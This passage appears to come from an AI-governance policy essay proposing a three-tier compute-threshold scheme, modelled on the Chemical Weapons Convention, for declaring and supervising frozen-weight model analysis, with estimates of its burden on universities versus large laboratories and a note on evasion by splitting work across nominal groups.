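The same rule could be trivial for one research group and severe for another. A scheme modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention might set three levels of control, according to how much frozen-weight analysis a developer does each year:

- Below 10²² FLOP, the developer doesn't have to declare anything.
- Between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, the developer declares each job in advance and keeps the results for spot checks.
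- Above 10²³ FLOP, the work takes place on supervised machines, with limits on data entering and leaving.

With a 70-billion-parameter model, a university group could do about 350 studies a year without a declaration, even if each covered 100,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. A group with eight H100 chips would reach the first threshold only if it ran all eight at half their rated speed for about a month. TrackStar's search of a whole training dataset would also stay below that threshold. A large laboratory that computed gradients for all of Llama 3.1 405B's training data would have to use supervised machines.

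Without the lowest level, universities would bear more of the burden. If each declaration took two weeks of a researcher's time, a group of five that did ten studies a year would use almost a tenth of its working time on paperwork. A laboratory with 100 researchers that did the same number of studies would use less than half a percent. A 180-day notice period could also take up about half of a one-year student project, while a large laboratory could work on other studies in the meantime.

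Having to use supervised machines could be a bigger problem for large companies than for universities. University researchers often study open-weight models, which they could load onto a shared machine without revealing secrets, but a company would have to expose a valuable private model. However, a company could probably afford a dedicated supervised facility at its own site, while universities might have to wait for time on a shared one.

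A developer could also abuse the lowest level by dividing its work among several nominally independent groups. If 100 groups each used 10²² FLOP without a declaration, together they would use ten times the post-training limit in the MIRI drafts. Casper and colleagues address a similar problem by treating organizations in a formal partnership as a single developer. That rule would cover a company's official partners, but inspectors would need financial records or whistleblowers to find secret ones.
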